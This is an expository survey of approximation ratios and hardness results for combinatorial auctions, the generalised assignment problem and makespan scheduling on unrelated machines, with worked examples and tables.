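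With two agents and 1,000 tasks, for example, the optimum is 2 under f and 1.5 under g. The auctioneer does not know the groups, so a query on 400 tasks will contain roughly 200 from each. Both valuations then give 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Mirrokni and colleagues adjust the valuations slightly so that they agree exactly on every set that is nearly balanced between the groups. The chance of querying an unbalanced set is exponentially small in the number of tasks, so the auctioneer needs exponentially many queries to tell whether the optimum is 2 or 1.5, a ratio of 4/3. As the number of agents grows, the ratio approaches e/(e − 1).

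This limit holds even with unlimited computing time. Subhash Khot and colleagues had earlier shown that improving on e/(e − 1) is also NP-hard for submodular valuations with short descriptions.

### Better queries and wider classes

Outside gross substitutes, the difficulty is turning the fractional solution found with demand queries into a real allocation. In the usual method, each agent draws one tentative set, with the fractions as probabilities. If several agents draw the same task, a lottery decides who keeps it. *The Submodular Welfare Problem with Demand Queries* (Feige and Vondrák, 2010) describes a lottery for n agents that gives each agent a probability of at least 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n of keeping any task it has drawn. This bound is always more than 1 − 1/e.

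This is enough for a ratio of e/(e − 1) even with XOS valuations. Each task the agent keeps still contributes its full price on the list that gives the tentative set its value, so an agent that keeps each task with probability 63% keeps at least 63% of that value on average. Subadditive valuations have no such price lists, so Uriel Feige needed a different rounding method to reach a ratio of 2.

The method may leave up to 1/e of the tasks in nobody's tentative set, but Feige and Vondrák construct submodular examples in which handing out these leftovers does not improve the ratio. Their algorithm instead lets each agent draw two tentative sets and combine parts of both. When the fractional solution is lopsided, it uses a simpler lottery that does better in that case. This raises the guaranteed fraction of the optimum above 1 − 1/e by only about 10^−12, or 10^−5 with a more technical proof.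 The gain is too small to matter in practice, but it shows that the 1 − 1/e limit comes from value queries, not from submodular allocation itself.

No one knows how much further the ratio can fall. *On the Hardness of Welfare Maximization in Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (Dobzinski and Vondrák, 2018) proves that achieving any ratio below 2e/(2e − 1) ≈ 1.23 requires exponential communication. The proof uses submodular valuations with exponentially many peaks, which are hidden sets of tasks worth more than other sets of the same size. No two peaks share many tasks, so one can raise the value around each separately without violating diminishing returns. The agents then have to find peaks that fit together, which is a form of the set disjointness problem. With two agents, the same method gives the same result for ratios below 18/17.

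Dobzinski and Vondrák also show that it is NP-hard to do better than 1.23 when each agent cares about only a constant number of tasks. Such an agent can write its valuation in a short table and answer any query about it immediately, so allowing more powerful queries can't remove this hardness.

For two subadditive agents, giving everything to the highest bidder achieves a ratio of 2. Ezra, Feldman and colleagues proved that improving on this ratio by any fixed margin requires exponential communication.

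| Valuations | Ratio achieved with polynomial communication | Limit for polynomial communication | Best ratio with value queries alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross substitutes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Submodular | e/(e − 1) − 10^−5 ≈ 1.58 | 2e/(2e − 1) ≈ 1.23 | e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58 |
| XOS | e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58 | e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58 | About √m |
| Subadditive | 2 | 2 | About √m |

The constant limits apply as the number of agents grows, and none of the limits in the table depends on P ≠ NP. In October 2026, Qiu still described the results for XOS and subadditive valuations as tight and those for submodular valuations as nearly tight. All these ratios assume that agents answer honestly. *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026) gives the best truthful mechanism for XOS valuations, with a ratio of order log log m.

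The last column of the table shows how much value queries can fail to reveal about XOS agents. Mirrokni and colleagues give each of √m agents a secret set of √m tasks, each worth 1 to that agent. The secret sets do not overlap, so the optimal welfare is m. An agent's value for any other set is at least slightly higher than the number of its secret tasks that a random set of that size would contain on average. A query therefore reveals something only if it includes an unusually large part of the agent's secret set. An auctioneer that cannot find the secret sets achieves welfare only a little above √m.

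### Adding agents with simple wishes

Single-minded agents can make communication harder for the others, as in the grid of row and column agents. In December 2025, Qiu and colleagues proved that adding such agents raises the best possible ratio from e/(e − 1) to 2 when the other agents have XOS valuations, and from 2 to 3 when they have subadditive ones.

This mixture came from research on truthful mechanisms. Ron, Thomas and colleagues (2024) showed in *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* that for three agents, each either subadditive or single-minded, no deterministic truthful mechanism with polynomial communication achieves a ratio below 1 + √3 ≈ 2.73. Without the truthfulness requirement, a ratio of 2 is possible for three agents. The comparison does not extend to many agents, because a ratio below 3 is then impossible even if the agents are honest.

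The XOS result comes from the grid, whose row agents have XOS valuations. In an example with four rows and six columns, each row agent has a list of column pairs. It earns 3 if it receives its own tasks in both columns of a listed pair, or 1.5 if it receives its task in only one of the two. Each column agent earns 2 from a complete column. Columns 5 and 6 are the only pair that appears on all four lists. Giving these two columns to the row agents and the other four to the column agents yields 12 + 8 = 20, while serving only the row agents or only the column agents yields 12.

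In a grid this small, the row agents can compare lists, but in the full construction the lists are exponentially long. Using a group that suits all the row agents reduces the column agents' welfare by only a small fraction ε of its maximum. Qiu and colleagues design the groups so that row agents relying on different groups cannot share columns efficiently. If such row agents receive a fraction δ of the columns, they get little more than a fraction δ of their maximum welfare, and the column agents get at most a fraction 1 − δ of theirs. When the two maximums are equal, total welfare is therefore close to one maximum for every δ, while the optimum is almost twice that.

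The construction needs many row agents because, with only a few, one could give each its own group and still leave most columns intact. When there are *a* row agents, the bound is 2(1 − 4/∛a), so ruling out ratios below 1.8 requires 64,000 row agents. By a separate argument, the single-minded agents already do some harm when there are two XOS agents.

For subadditive agents, Qiu and colleagues enlarge each column and let these agents compete for the tasks inside it. Dividing the tasks within a column is also hard, so a protocol that finds the common group can still lose half the value. If the subadditive agents can earn 2 and the single-minded ones 1, the optimum is close to 3, while a protocol with polynomial communication cannot get much more than 1.

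A protocol cannot avoid the hardness by spreading the subadditive agents out so that only a few compete in each column, because the competition can be made hard for every group of two or more. XOS valuations lack this property, which is why their ratio goes no higher than 2.

A simple algorithm achieves the ratio of 3. It computes the best allocation to the single-minded agents alone, finds an allocation to the subadditive agents alone that is within a factor of 2 of the best, and chooses the better of the two. If the optimum gives the single-minded agents a total value of A and the subadditive agents a total of B, the chosen allocation is worth at least the larger of A and B/2, which is never less than (A + B)/3.

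For XOS agents, the same approach gives only 1 + e/(e − 1) ≈ 2.58, so reaching a ratio of 2 requires a more careful method. The usual lottery for each task works badly for single-minded agents, because an agent that needs ten tasks and keeps each independently with probability 63% gets all ten only about 1% of the time. Qiu and colleagues therefore merge the single-minded agents into one surrogate agent, which draws a tentative set like the other agents. A single coin toss then decides whether it keeps the whole set or nothing.

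The XOS agents then follow in a fixed order. For each task, the probabilities that each agent draws it add up to at most 1. If every earlier agent that draws the task keeps it half the time, the task has been taken with probability at most one half, so the next agent can also keep it half the time. Each XOS agent therefore retains at least half its expected value. So does the surrogate, which shares its tasks among the single-minded agents as well as possible.

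## Agents with limited capacity

In the generalised assignment problem, each agent i has a capacity B_i, such as 40 hours a week. Assigning task j to agent i uses s_ij of that capacity and yields a value of v_ij. The aim is to maximise the total value without exceeding any agent's capacity. Some tasks may remain unassigned.

An agent here earns nothing for a task that fits only in part, unlike the contractor whose client pays for at most 40 hours, so returns need not diminish. Suppose an agent has 4 hours and can be given one 4-hour task worth 5 and two 2-hour tasks worth 3 each. If it already has the long task, adding one short task leaves its value at 5, but adding both raises it to 6. The valuation is still XOS, with one price list for each set of tasks that fits.

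### Counted and measured capacity

If all tasks take up the same amount of an agent's capacity, the capacity is a limit on the number of tasks. For example, an agent with 40 hours can do three 12-hour tasks. Copying the agent's row in the table solves this case, and a flow algorithm solves it without the copies. The algorithm treats each assignment as one unit of flow from a source to an agent, then to a task, then to a sink. The link into an agent can carry as many units as the agent can do tasks, and every other link can carry one. A unit from agent i to task j adds v_ij to the total value. Because all the limits are whole numbers, some flow of the highest value consists of whole units, and polynomial-time algorithms can find it.

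This fails when tasks differ in size or capacity does not divide evenly among them. Suppose an agent has 10 hours and there are two 6-hour tasks worth 1 each. If the agent could do fractions of tasks, it would earn 10/6 ≈ 1.67, but it can finish only one task and so earns 1. Rounding the capacity down to one task fixes this example, but if some tasks take 6 hours and others 3, the limit can't be expressed as a single number of tasks.

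### From one agent to many

With one agent, the problem is the knapsack problem. It is NP-hard, because it contains Subset Sum as the case where each task's value equals its size. However, an algorithm can come as close to the optimum as desired:

1. Discard any task that does not fit on its own, and let V be the highest remaining value.
2. Round every value down to a multiple of εV/m, where m is the number of tasks.
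3. Consider the tasks one by one and record, for each total of rounded values, the least capacity that achieves it.
4. Choose the highest total that fits.

Rounding loses at most εV/m per task, or εV altogether, and the optimum is at least V, so the result is at least 1 − ε times the optimum. The method tracks at most about m²/ε totals, so it takes about m³/ε steps. *A Poisson Process for Submodular Maximization* (2026) cites a newer algorithm that needs only about m + 1/ε² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

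The problem is harder with several agents, even if they differ only in capacity. Chekuri and Khanna (2005), in *A PTAS for the Multiple Knapsack Problem*, still achieve a ratio of 1 + ε for any fixed ε > 0, but their running time is not polynomial in 1/ε. No algorithm can achieve this ratio in time polynomial in both the input size and 1/ε unless P = NP, even for two identical agents. The proof uses the numbers of a PARTITION problem as task sizes, makes every task worth 1, and gives each agent a capacity of half the total size. All m tasks fit if the numbers can be split into two sets with equal sums, and otherwise at most m − 1 fit. Such an algorithm could distinguish these cases by setting ε = 1/(m + 1), which would solve PARTITION in polynomial time.

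If a task's size depends on which agent does it, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio below a certain constant greater than 1 unless P = NP. Chekuri and Khanna's proof starts from the problem of deciding whether k triples from a list of t cover every element exactly once. Each triple has one element from each of three groups of k elements. Every triple becomes an agent with capacity 3, and every element becomes a task worth 1. An element's task has size 1 for agents whose triple contains it and 1 + δ for all others, where δ is a small positive number. Another 2(t − k) filler tasks, also worth 1 each, have size 1 + δ for every agent.

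Any agent can do two tasks, but it can do three only if they are the elements of its own triple. If k triples cover every element, their agents do three tasks each, the other t − k agents do two each, and no task remains; otherwise, some tasks must remain. Even when no element is in more than three triples, it is NP-hard to distinguish a perfect cover from cases in which every collection of non-overlapping triples falls short of k by a fixed fraction. In those cases, a fixed fraction of the tasks also remains unfinished. The result holds however small δ is, so even tiny differences between agents are enough to make the problem hard.

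The same is true if sizes are the same for all agents and only the values differ, provided there are at least two sizes. With a single size, the flow algorithm applies.

### Cutting fractional tasks into slots

A natural way to approximate the problem is to let agents share tasks, solve the easier problem that results, and round the solution. Let x_ij be agent i's share of task j. The linear program is to maximise

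Σ_i Σ_j v_ij x_ij

subject to

- Σ_i x_ij ≤ 1 for every task j,
- Σ_j s_ij x_ij ≤ B_i for every agent i,
- x_ij ≥ 0, and x_ij = 0 if s_ij > B_i.

Shmoys and Tardos (1993), in *An approximation algorithm for the generalized assignment problem*, found a way to turn such shares into whole tasks. They worked with costs and required every task to be done, but Chekuri and Khanna show that the method also works for values:

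1. For each agent, list the tasks of which it has a share, from largest to smallest.
2. Lay the shares end to end in this order and cut the line into slots of length 1. The last slot may be shorter. A task whose share crosses a cut belongs to both slots.
3. Match tasks with slots so that the total value is as high as possible. Each slot takes at most one task, which must be one of those with a share in it.
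4. Give each agent the tasks in its slots.

Step 3 is an assignment problem, and the shares are a fractional solution to it. A fractional assignment cannot be worth more than the best whole one, because the row and column numbers of the Hungarian algorithm bound the value of both. The matching is therefore worth at least as much as the solution of the linear program.

An agent's tasks may now exceed its capacity, but only by one task. Every task in the second slot is at most as large as every task in the first, so it is no larger than the average size in the first slot, weighted by the shares. Likewise, a task in the third slot is no larger than the average in the second, and so on. All slots but the last have length 1, so these averages add up to at most Σ_j s_ij x_ij, which is at most B_i. The tasks from the second slot onwards therefore fit together, and the task from the first slot fits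 on its own.

If an agent is overloaded, it keeps either the task from its first slot or all the others, whichever is worth more. This preserves at least half of its value, so the ratio is 2.

Consider two agents with 6 hours each and four tasks:

| | Hours | Value to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Task B | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Task C | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Task D | 1 | 1 | 3 |

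In the best fractional solution, agent 1 does A and half of B, while agent 2 does the other half of B, C and D. Both work exactly 6 hours. The total value is 8 + 6 + 7 + 3 = 24, which is clearly optimal because every task earns its highest possible value. The shares give these slots:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | A | ½ B | |
| Agent 2 | ½ B, ½ C | ½ C, ½ D | ½ D |

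One matching worth 24 gives A to agent 1 and puts B, C and D in agent 2's three slots. Agent 2 then has 8 hours of work. The average sizes in its first two slots are 3.5 and 2 hours, so the tasks in the second and third slots can take at most 5.5 hours together, and here they take 4. Agent 2 can keep either B, worth 6, or C and D, worth 10, so it drops B, which leaves a total value of 18.

This happens to be the best real allocation. No agent has time for two of the tasks A, B and C, so one must be left undone, and dropping B loses the least value.

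The linear program cannot support a guarantee better than 2. In the example with two 6-hour tasks, it overestimates the optimum by a factor of 1.67, and this factor approaches 2 as the task length approaches 5 hours from above. The guarantee is much better when all tasks are small. If no task takes more than a fraction δ of an agent's capacity, solving the linear program with every capacity reduced by that fraction loses at most a fraction δ of the value, and the one extra task per agent then fits in the reserved capacity. With tasks of at most 5% of capacity, the ratio is 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05.

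A ratio of almost 2 is also possible without a linear program. *An efficient approximation for the Generalized Assignment Problem* (Cohen, Katzir and Raz, 2006) turns any knapsack algorithm with ratio α into an algorithm for many agents with ratio 1 + α. The agents take turns choosing tasks, and each may take over tasks from earlier agents. When an agent chooses, a task counts only for the amount by which its value to that agent exceeds its value to the current holder. In the example, agent 1 first picks A and D. Agent 2 then picks C, worth 7, and takes over D for a gain of 3 − 1 = 2, so the total is again 18.

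To prove the ratio, let p_j be the value of task j to its final holder, or 0 if no agent holds it. These values add up to the total achieved, ALG, and the agents' gains also add up to ALG. A task's value to its holder never falls during the procedure. Agent i could therefore have gained at least Σ (v_ij − p_j) on its turn, summing over the tasks that the optimal allocation gives it, and it actually gained at least 1/α of that. Summing over the agents gives α × ALG ≥ OPT − ALG, where OPT is the optimal value, so OPT ≤ (1 + α) × ALG.

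### Sharing out whole sets

The first linear program can overestimate the achievable value because it lets an agent fill its last free hours with part of a task. The configuration linear program prevents this by using the earlier linear program over fractions of sets but allowing only sets that fit within an agent's capacity. Each agent's fractions add up to at most 1, and so do the fractions, across all agents, of the sets that contain a given task.

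In the four-task example, no set of tasks that fits within an agent's capacity contains more than one of A, B and C. The agents can therefore get at most 8 and 7 from these tasks, plus 3 from D, so the program's value falls from 24 to the true optimum of 18.

For an agent with limited capacity, a demand query at prices p_j is a knapsack problem with values v_ij − p_j. An algorithm can answer it almost exactly, which is enough to solve the configuration program to any desired precision in polynomial time.

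*Tight Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Separable Assignment Problems* (Fleischer, Goemans and colleagues, 2011) uses this program to achieve a ratio of e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58. Each agent independently draws a tentative set, as in the method for XOS agents, but a task that several agents draw goes to the one that values it most instead of being assigned by lottery. Each agent stays within its capacity because it receives only tasks from the set it drew, which fits.

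If we rank the agents by their value for a task and let Y be the sum of the top k agents' probabilities of drawing it, then at least one of those k agents draws it with probability at least 1 − e^(−Y). Since Y is at most 1, this is at least (1 − 1/e)Y. The inequality holds for every k, so the task's expected value is at least 63% of its contribution to the linear program. With n agents the fraction is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, which is 3/4 for two agents and gives a ratio of 4/3.

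Solving such a large program is slow. *A Poisson Process for Submodular Maximization* gives an algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the same ratio in about nm/ε + n/ε² steps, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

Fleischer and colleagues also consider agents with other restrictions on which sets fit. Under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm improves on e/(e − 1) for this wider problem, even if finding the best set for a single agent is easy. A polynomial-time algorithm that does better for agents with limited capacity must therefore use the fact that their restriction is a limit on total size.

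### How much better the ratio could be

Feige and Vondrák found such an improvement, which shows that 1 − 1/e is not the limit, but the gain is tiny. Vondrák (2007), in *Submodularity in Combinatorial Optimization*, puts it at about 10^−120 of the optimum. For any finite number of agents n, the fraction 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n is already slightly above 1 − 1/e, so the new method gives a better guarantee only if there are at least 10^120 agents.

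Vondrák illustrates the difficulty with n agents who can do one task each. One task is worth 1 to every agent, and n others are worth 1/n² each. One optimal solution of the configuration program gives each agent the valuable task with probability 1/n and otherwise a low-value task of its own. With probability (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%, no agent draws the valuable task, and none can take it afterwards because all are full. A better method must sometimes hold back tasks that agents have drawn, to make room for others.

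The configuration program itself can overestimate the optimum by a factor of at least 5/4. In Vondrák's example, rescaled here, two agents have 2 hours each:

| | Agent 1: hours | Agent 1: value | Agent 2: hours | Agent 2: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Task B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Task C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Agent 1 can receive half of {A, B} and half of {C}, while agent 2 receives half of {A} and half of {B, C}. This is worth 2.5 to each, or 5 in total. A real allocation worth 5 would have to give one agent a value of at least 3. That agent would need two tasks, which leaves the other agent a task worth 1. The best real allocation is therefore worth 4.

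In *On the Approximability of Budgeted Allocations and Improved Lower Bounds*, Chakrabarty and Goel proved that achieving any constant ratio below 11/10 is NP-hard. This remained the best bound for over 15 years. In May 2026, Viswanathan's *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP* raised it to 145/129 ≈ 1.124, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture. OpenAI proved the conjecture that October, so the new bound now requires only P ≠ NP.

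In Viswanathan's construction, an agent can do either one large task, which fills its whole capacity, or any number of small tasks, which take up almost none. There are enough large tasks for two-thirds of the agents, and these tasks are worth 64/81 in total. The small tasks are worth 1 in total, and each has value for only four agents.

In some instances, a hidden pattern allows two-thirds of the agents to take the large tasks while leaving an interested agent free for almost every small task. The total value is close to 1 + 64/81 = 145/81. In the other instances, no choice of agents does noticeably better than a random one. If a random fraction q of the agents take large tasks, all four agents interested in a small task are busy with probability q⁴. The total value is therefore 1 − q⁴ + (32/27)q, which reaches its maximum of 129/81 at q = 2/3. Distinguishing the two kinds of instance is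 NP-hard, which gives the ratio of 145/129.

| Agents and tasks | Best ratio in polynomial time | Limit if P ≠ NP |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of agents, all tasks the same size | 1 | 1 |
| One agent | 1 + ε, with time polynomial in 1/ε | No exact algorithm |
| Agents differ only in capacity | 1 + ε | Time not polynomial in 1/ε |
| Sizes and values both depend on the agent | Just under e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58 | 145/129 ≈ 1.124 |

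Viswanathan's bound applies even if sizes do not depend on the agent. The best possible ratio for the general problem thus lies between 1.124 and 1.58. Rounding the configuration program cannot by itself prove a ratio below 1.25.

Suppliers and clients can also both have limited capacity, with each contract using the same amount of capacity on both sides. For the problem of choosing contracts to maximize total value, Goemans and Pan (2026), in *A Better-Than-3 Approximation Algorithm for Demand Matching via Knapsack Intersection LP*, achieve an approximation ratio of 2 + ε. If any two parties may sign a contract, not just a supplier and a client, their ratio is 3/2 + √2 + ε ≈ 2.914, the first below 3.

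## Finishing the last task as early as possible

Suppose every task must be done and the agents have no preset capacities. The aim is to find the minimum makespan, which is the smallest T such that the agents can finish all the tasks with at most T hours of work each. In the unrelated machines model, agent i needs p_ij hours for task j, and these times need not follow any pattern, so an agent may be the fastest at one task and the slowest at another.

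The literature discusses makespan and social welfare together because both start from the same table of times, but makespan is a maximum and social welfare is a sum. With additive costs, this difference accounts for the whole difficulty of makespan. The maximum can also serve as a standard of fairness. *Online Fair Division under Eligibility Constraints* (2026) treats the tasks as chores, so the minimum makespan is the smallest possible burden on the most burdened agent. Nisan and Ronen made makespan their main example because VCG optimises a sum rather than a maximum.

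For items that agents want, the corresponding aim is to maximise the value of the smallest share. *Scheduling Problems with Constrained Rejections* (2025) calls this the dual of makespan minimisation, but it is better known as the Santa Claus problem, in which the items are presents and the agents are children. It is harder to approximate than makespan. The best polynomial-time algorithms have a ratio of order m^ε for any fixed ε > 0, which grows with the number of items m.

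### A schedule at most twice as long as necessary

In 1981, the best polynomial-time algorithm for unrelated machines guaranteed a ratio of 2√n. Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos (1987), in *Approximation Algorithms for Scheduling Unrelated Parallel Machines*, brought this down to 2 for any number of agents. Their algorithm tests one deadline T at a time:

1. Rule out every agent-task pair with p_ij > T, because no schedule that meets the deadline can use it.
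2. Let agents share tasks, and look for shares x_ij ≥ 0 that add up to 1 for every task and keep Σ_j p_ij x_ij ≤ T for every agent. If there are none, no schedule meets the deadline.
3. Otherwise, take a basic solution of this linear program, which is a corner of the set of all solutions. Any task that one agent does entirely stays with that agent.
4. Give each leftover task to one of the agents that share it, in such a way that no agent receives more than one leftover.

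An agent's whole tasks take at most T hours, and step 1 ensures that its leftover does too, so the makespan is at most 2T. To find the deadline T, the algorithm first gives every task to its fastest agent. If the resulting makespan is t, the optimum lies between t/n and t. The algorithm then repeatedly halves this range to find the smallest whole number T for which shares exist. If all times are whole numbers, this T is no larger than the optimum.

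Step 4 relies on the shape of a basic solution. Consider the graph that has a point for every agent and every task, and a line wherever an agent has a share of a task. Each connected part of this graph has at most as many lines as points. If a part had more, it would have more shares than equations fixing them, since there is only one equation for each task and one for each fully loaded agent. One could then shift the shares slightly in some direction, or in the opposite direction, without breaking any constraint. The solution would lie midway between two others, so it would not be a corner.

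A connected drawing with no more lines than points has at most one cycle, and everything else branches off it like a tree. Tasks with a single line are already assigned whole to one agent, so they can be set aside. Agents and tasks alternate around a cycle, so each task there can go to the next agent along. Every other leftover task has at least two lines, so at least one leads away from the cycle, or from a chosen root if there is no cycle, and the task goes to the agent at the end of that line. Each agent off the cycle has at most one line leading inwards, so it receives at most one leftover task.

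In the three-agent table, the smallest workable deadline is 5 hours. Agent 3 can't be given task B, which would take it 6 hours, and agent 2 can't be given task C, which would take it 8. One basic solution gives B to agent 1 and A to agent 2, and splits C equally between agents 1 and 3. Agent 1 then works 3 hours on B and 2 on C, for a total of 5. Only C still has to be assigned to a single agent. Assigning it to agent 3 gives the optimal makespan of 5 hours, while assigning it to agent 1 gives 7.

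Lenstra and colleagues also show that the result can be almost twice the optimum. Suppose n identical agents face one task of n hours and n(n − 1) tasks of 1 hour. The best schedule gives one agent the long task and each of the others n short tasks, so it takes n hours. A basic solution may instead give every agent n − 1 short tasks and an equal share of the long one. The agent who then gets the whole long task works for 2n − 1 hours. With 10 agents, that is 19 hours instead of 10.

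Only long tasks cause such losses. Rounding adds at most one leftover task to each agent's load, so if no task takes more than a tenth of the minimum makespan, the ratio is at most 1.1.

Potts's earlier algorithm (1985) also reached a ratio of 2, but it searched through possible placements of the leftovers, which could take n^(n−1) times a polynomial number of steps. For 20 agents, the first factor is about 5 × 10^24. The near-forest makes that search unnecessary. Shmoys and Tardos's slot rounding later gave the same bound for any fractional solution, basic or not.

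### Why no ratio below 3/2 is possible

Lenstra and colleagues prove their limit by a reduction from three-dimensional matching. That problem involves three groups of k elements and a list of triples, each containing one element from each group, and the goal is to choose k triples that cover every element exactly once. The hardness of this problem also makes task allocation with capacity limits hard to approximate.

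Every triple becomes an agent. Every b and every c becomes a task that takes 1 hour for the agents whose triple contains it and 3 hours for all others. Each a that appears in r triples becomes r − 1 blocking tasks, which take 2 hours for the agents with those triples and 3 hours for all others.

In a 2-hour schedule, the blocking tasks for each a fully occupy all but one of its agents. The k remaining agents have 2k hours between them for 2k one-hour tasks, so each must do the b and the c of its own triple. Their triples therefore cover every element exactly once. Conversely, any such cover gives a 2-hour schedule.

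For example, if the triples are (a₁, b₁, c₁), (a₁, b₁, c₂) and (a₂, b₂, c₂), there is one blocking task, for agents 1 and 2. If agent 2 takes it, agent 1 can do b₁ and c₁, agent 3 can do b₂ and c₂, and everyone finishes in 2 hours. If agent 1 takes it, no other agent can do c₁ in 1 hour, so the makespan is at least 3.

All times are whole numbers, so a makespan above 2 is at least 3. An algorithm with a ratio below 3/2 would therefore find a 2-hour schedule whenever one exists, and so solve three-dimensional matching. No polynomial-time algorithm can do that unless P = NP. A simpler construction in the same paper uses a deadline of 3 hours and rules out only ratios below 4/3, because the next possible makespan is 4. A deadline of 1 hour would rule out every ratio below 2 if the question were hard, but each agent could then do at most one task, which makes it an easy matching problem.

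### Still between 3/2 and 2

*A minimum witness for the 3/2 configuration-linear-program gap in two-weight graph balancing* (2026) reports that neither limit has essentially moved in thirty-six years. Shchepin and Vakhania refined the rounding in 2005 to get a ratio of 2 − 1/n, which approaches 2 as the number of agents, n, grows. *Diverse Schedules for Makespan Minimization on Unrelated Machines* (Bruchhold, Mnich and colleagues, October 2026) still reports that nobody has obtained a constant ratio below 2 for the general problem. Its own method keeps the ratio of 2 but produces several schedules instead of one. For any achievable deadline T, each schedule has makespan at most 2T, and their assignments differ in total at least as much as those of any equally large collection of schedules that meet T.

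Better rounding of the same linear program cannot close the gap. Suppose each of n agents has a task of n − 1 hours that only it can do, and there is one more task of n hours that anyone can do. In the linear program, the agents can share the extra task equally, so each works n hours. In a real schedule, one agent must do the whole extra task and works 2n − 1 hours.

The configuration program shares out whole sets of tasks that fit within the deadline. It gives the right answer here because an agent's own task and the extra one fit together only if the deadline is at least 2n − 1. But on other inputs the optimum is about twice the program's bound, according to *Integrality gap preserving reductions* (2026). Rounding the program therefore cannot bring the ratio below 2 by any fixed margin on unrelated machines in general either.

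### Cases that allow better ratios

If the agents are identical, the simplest method is to give each task in turn to the agent that is free first. Ronald Graham showed in 1966 that this method's ratio is 2 − 1/n. Let p be the length of a task that finishes last, and W the total work. When that task started, every other agent was still busy, so it started by time (W − p)/n and finished by W/n + (1 − 1/n)p. Both W/n and p are at most the minimum makespan, which gives the ratio. The example with one long task and n(n − 1) short ones shows that the bound is exact, since the method spreads the short tasks evenly if they come first.

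Hochbaum and Shmoys achieved a ratio of 1 + ε for identical agents in 1987. For a given deadline T, they set aside the tasks shorter than εT and round the lengths of the others down to multiples of ε²T. The long tasks then have at most about 1/ε² different lengths, and no agent can do more than 1/ε of them by the deadline, so an algorithm can try the possible combinations in polynomial time for any fixed ε. It then fills the gaps with the short tasks. A year later, Hochbaum and Shmoys extended the result to agents that differ only in speed.

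With a fixed number of agents, a ratio of 1 + ε is possible even if the times follow no pattern. Horowitz and Sahni gave an algorithm in 1976 whose running time is also polynomial in 1/ε. Lenstra and colleagues gave an alternative that needs less memory. An assignment is long if it takes more than εT. Their algorithm tries every way to choose the long assignments and uses their rounding method for the rest, which adds at most εT to any agent's load. An agent has time for fewer than 1/ε long tasks, so there are fewer than (m + 1)^(n/ε) combinations. Even for three agents, 50 tasks and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 10^51.

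Exact solutions are practical if the task times are small whole numbers. *Fast Makespan Minimization via Short ILPs* (Hermelin and Shabtay, 2026) gives an algorithm for a fixed number of agents that differ in speed. With n agents and m tasks of length at most p, it takes about p^(2n+2) + m steps, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, while earlier methods took about (pm)^(n−1). For three agents and a million tasks of at most 5 hours, this is about 1.4 million steps instead of 25 trillion.

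In restricted assignment, each task takes the same time for every agent that can do it, but some agents cannot do it at all. The limit of 3/2 still applies, and the best polynomial-time ratio is still 2 − 1/n. Here, however, the configuration program helps. Svensson's *Santa Claus Schedules Jobs on Unrelated Machines* (2011) used it to estimate the minimum makespan within a factor of about 33/17 ≈ 1.94 in polynomial time. The proof shows that a schedule this good exists, but its local search may take exponential time to find one. Jansen and Rohwedder later improved the factor to 11/6 + ε ≈ 1.83 and found the schedule in quasi-polynomial time, which grows like m^(log m) rather than a fixed power of m. The configuration program's worst-case ratio for restricted assignment lies somewhere between 3/2 and 11/6.

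Chakrabarty, Khanna and Li (2014) proved in *On (1,ε)-Restricted Assignment Makespan Minimization* that polynomial-time algorithms can achieve an approximation ratio below 2 by a fixed but very small margin if the tasks have only two lengths, 1 and ε.

Another special case is graph balancing, in which at most two agents can do each task. With agents drawn as points and tasks as lines between them, a schedule directs each line towards the agent that does the task. The best ratio is 1.75, or 3/2 if the tasks have only two lengths.

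| Agents and tasks | Best ratio in polynomial time | Limit if P ≠ NP |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of agents, any times | 1 + ε, with time polynomial in 1/ε | No exact algorithm |
| Any number of agents, identical or differing in speed | 1 + ε | Time not polynomial in 1/ε |
| Two possible agents per task, two task lengths | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| Two possible agents per task, any lengths | 1.75 | 3/2 |
| Restricted assignment | 2 − 1/n | 3/2 |
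| Unrelated machines | 2 − 1/n | 3/2 |

### Advice about the long tasks

Since long tasks cause the losses, how much would an algorithm need to know about them to do better? In *Trusted Advice for Scheduling on Unrelated Machines*, Schieber, Shachnai and Tamir (2026) suppose that an oracle knows an optimal schedule and truthfully answers one question about it. A task counts as long if its processing time in that schedule exceeds a threshold, which the algorithm sets as a fraction of the linear program's lower bound on the makespan.

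If the oracle reveals which agent does each long task, the algorithm fixes those assignments and rounds the others. The resulting finishing time exceeds the optimum by at most the threshold, so a low threshold gives a ratio of 1 + ε. If the oracle reveals only one long task for each agent that has any, the ratio is (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618.

The weakest oracle reveals only which agents do a long task, without identifying any task. This still gives a factor of √3 ≈ 1.732. The algorithm assumes that each of these agents does exactly one long task, and its linear program treats that task as only as long as the threshold. Basic solutions then have the near-forest shape again. Most of the proof bounds how much worse the result can get when the task is longer than the threshold or the agent has several long tasks. The same oracle gives 1.686 for restricted assignment and 1.654 for graph balancing.

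The weakest oracle gives one yes or no per agent, so an algorithm could replace it by trying all 2^n answers and keeping the best schedule, which takes about a million runs for 20 agents. With this advice, achieving a ratio below 3/2 is still NP-hard when the threshold is at most half the minimum makespan, even for graph balancing. Schieber and colleagues had to build new hard cases to show this, because in the older reductions the agents with long tasks are exactly those whose triples are outside the cover, so the oracle's answer would reveal the solution. Revealing the minimum makespan would not help, since the classic reductions still hold when that number is known.

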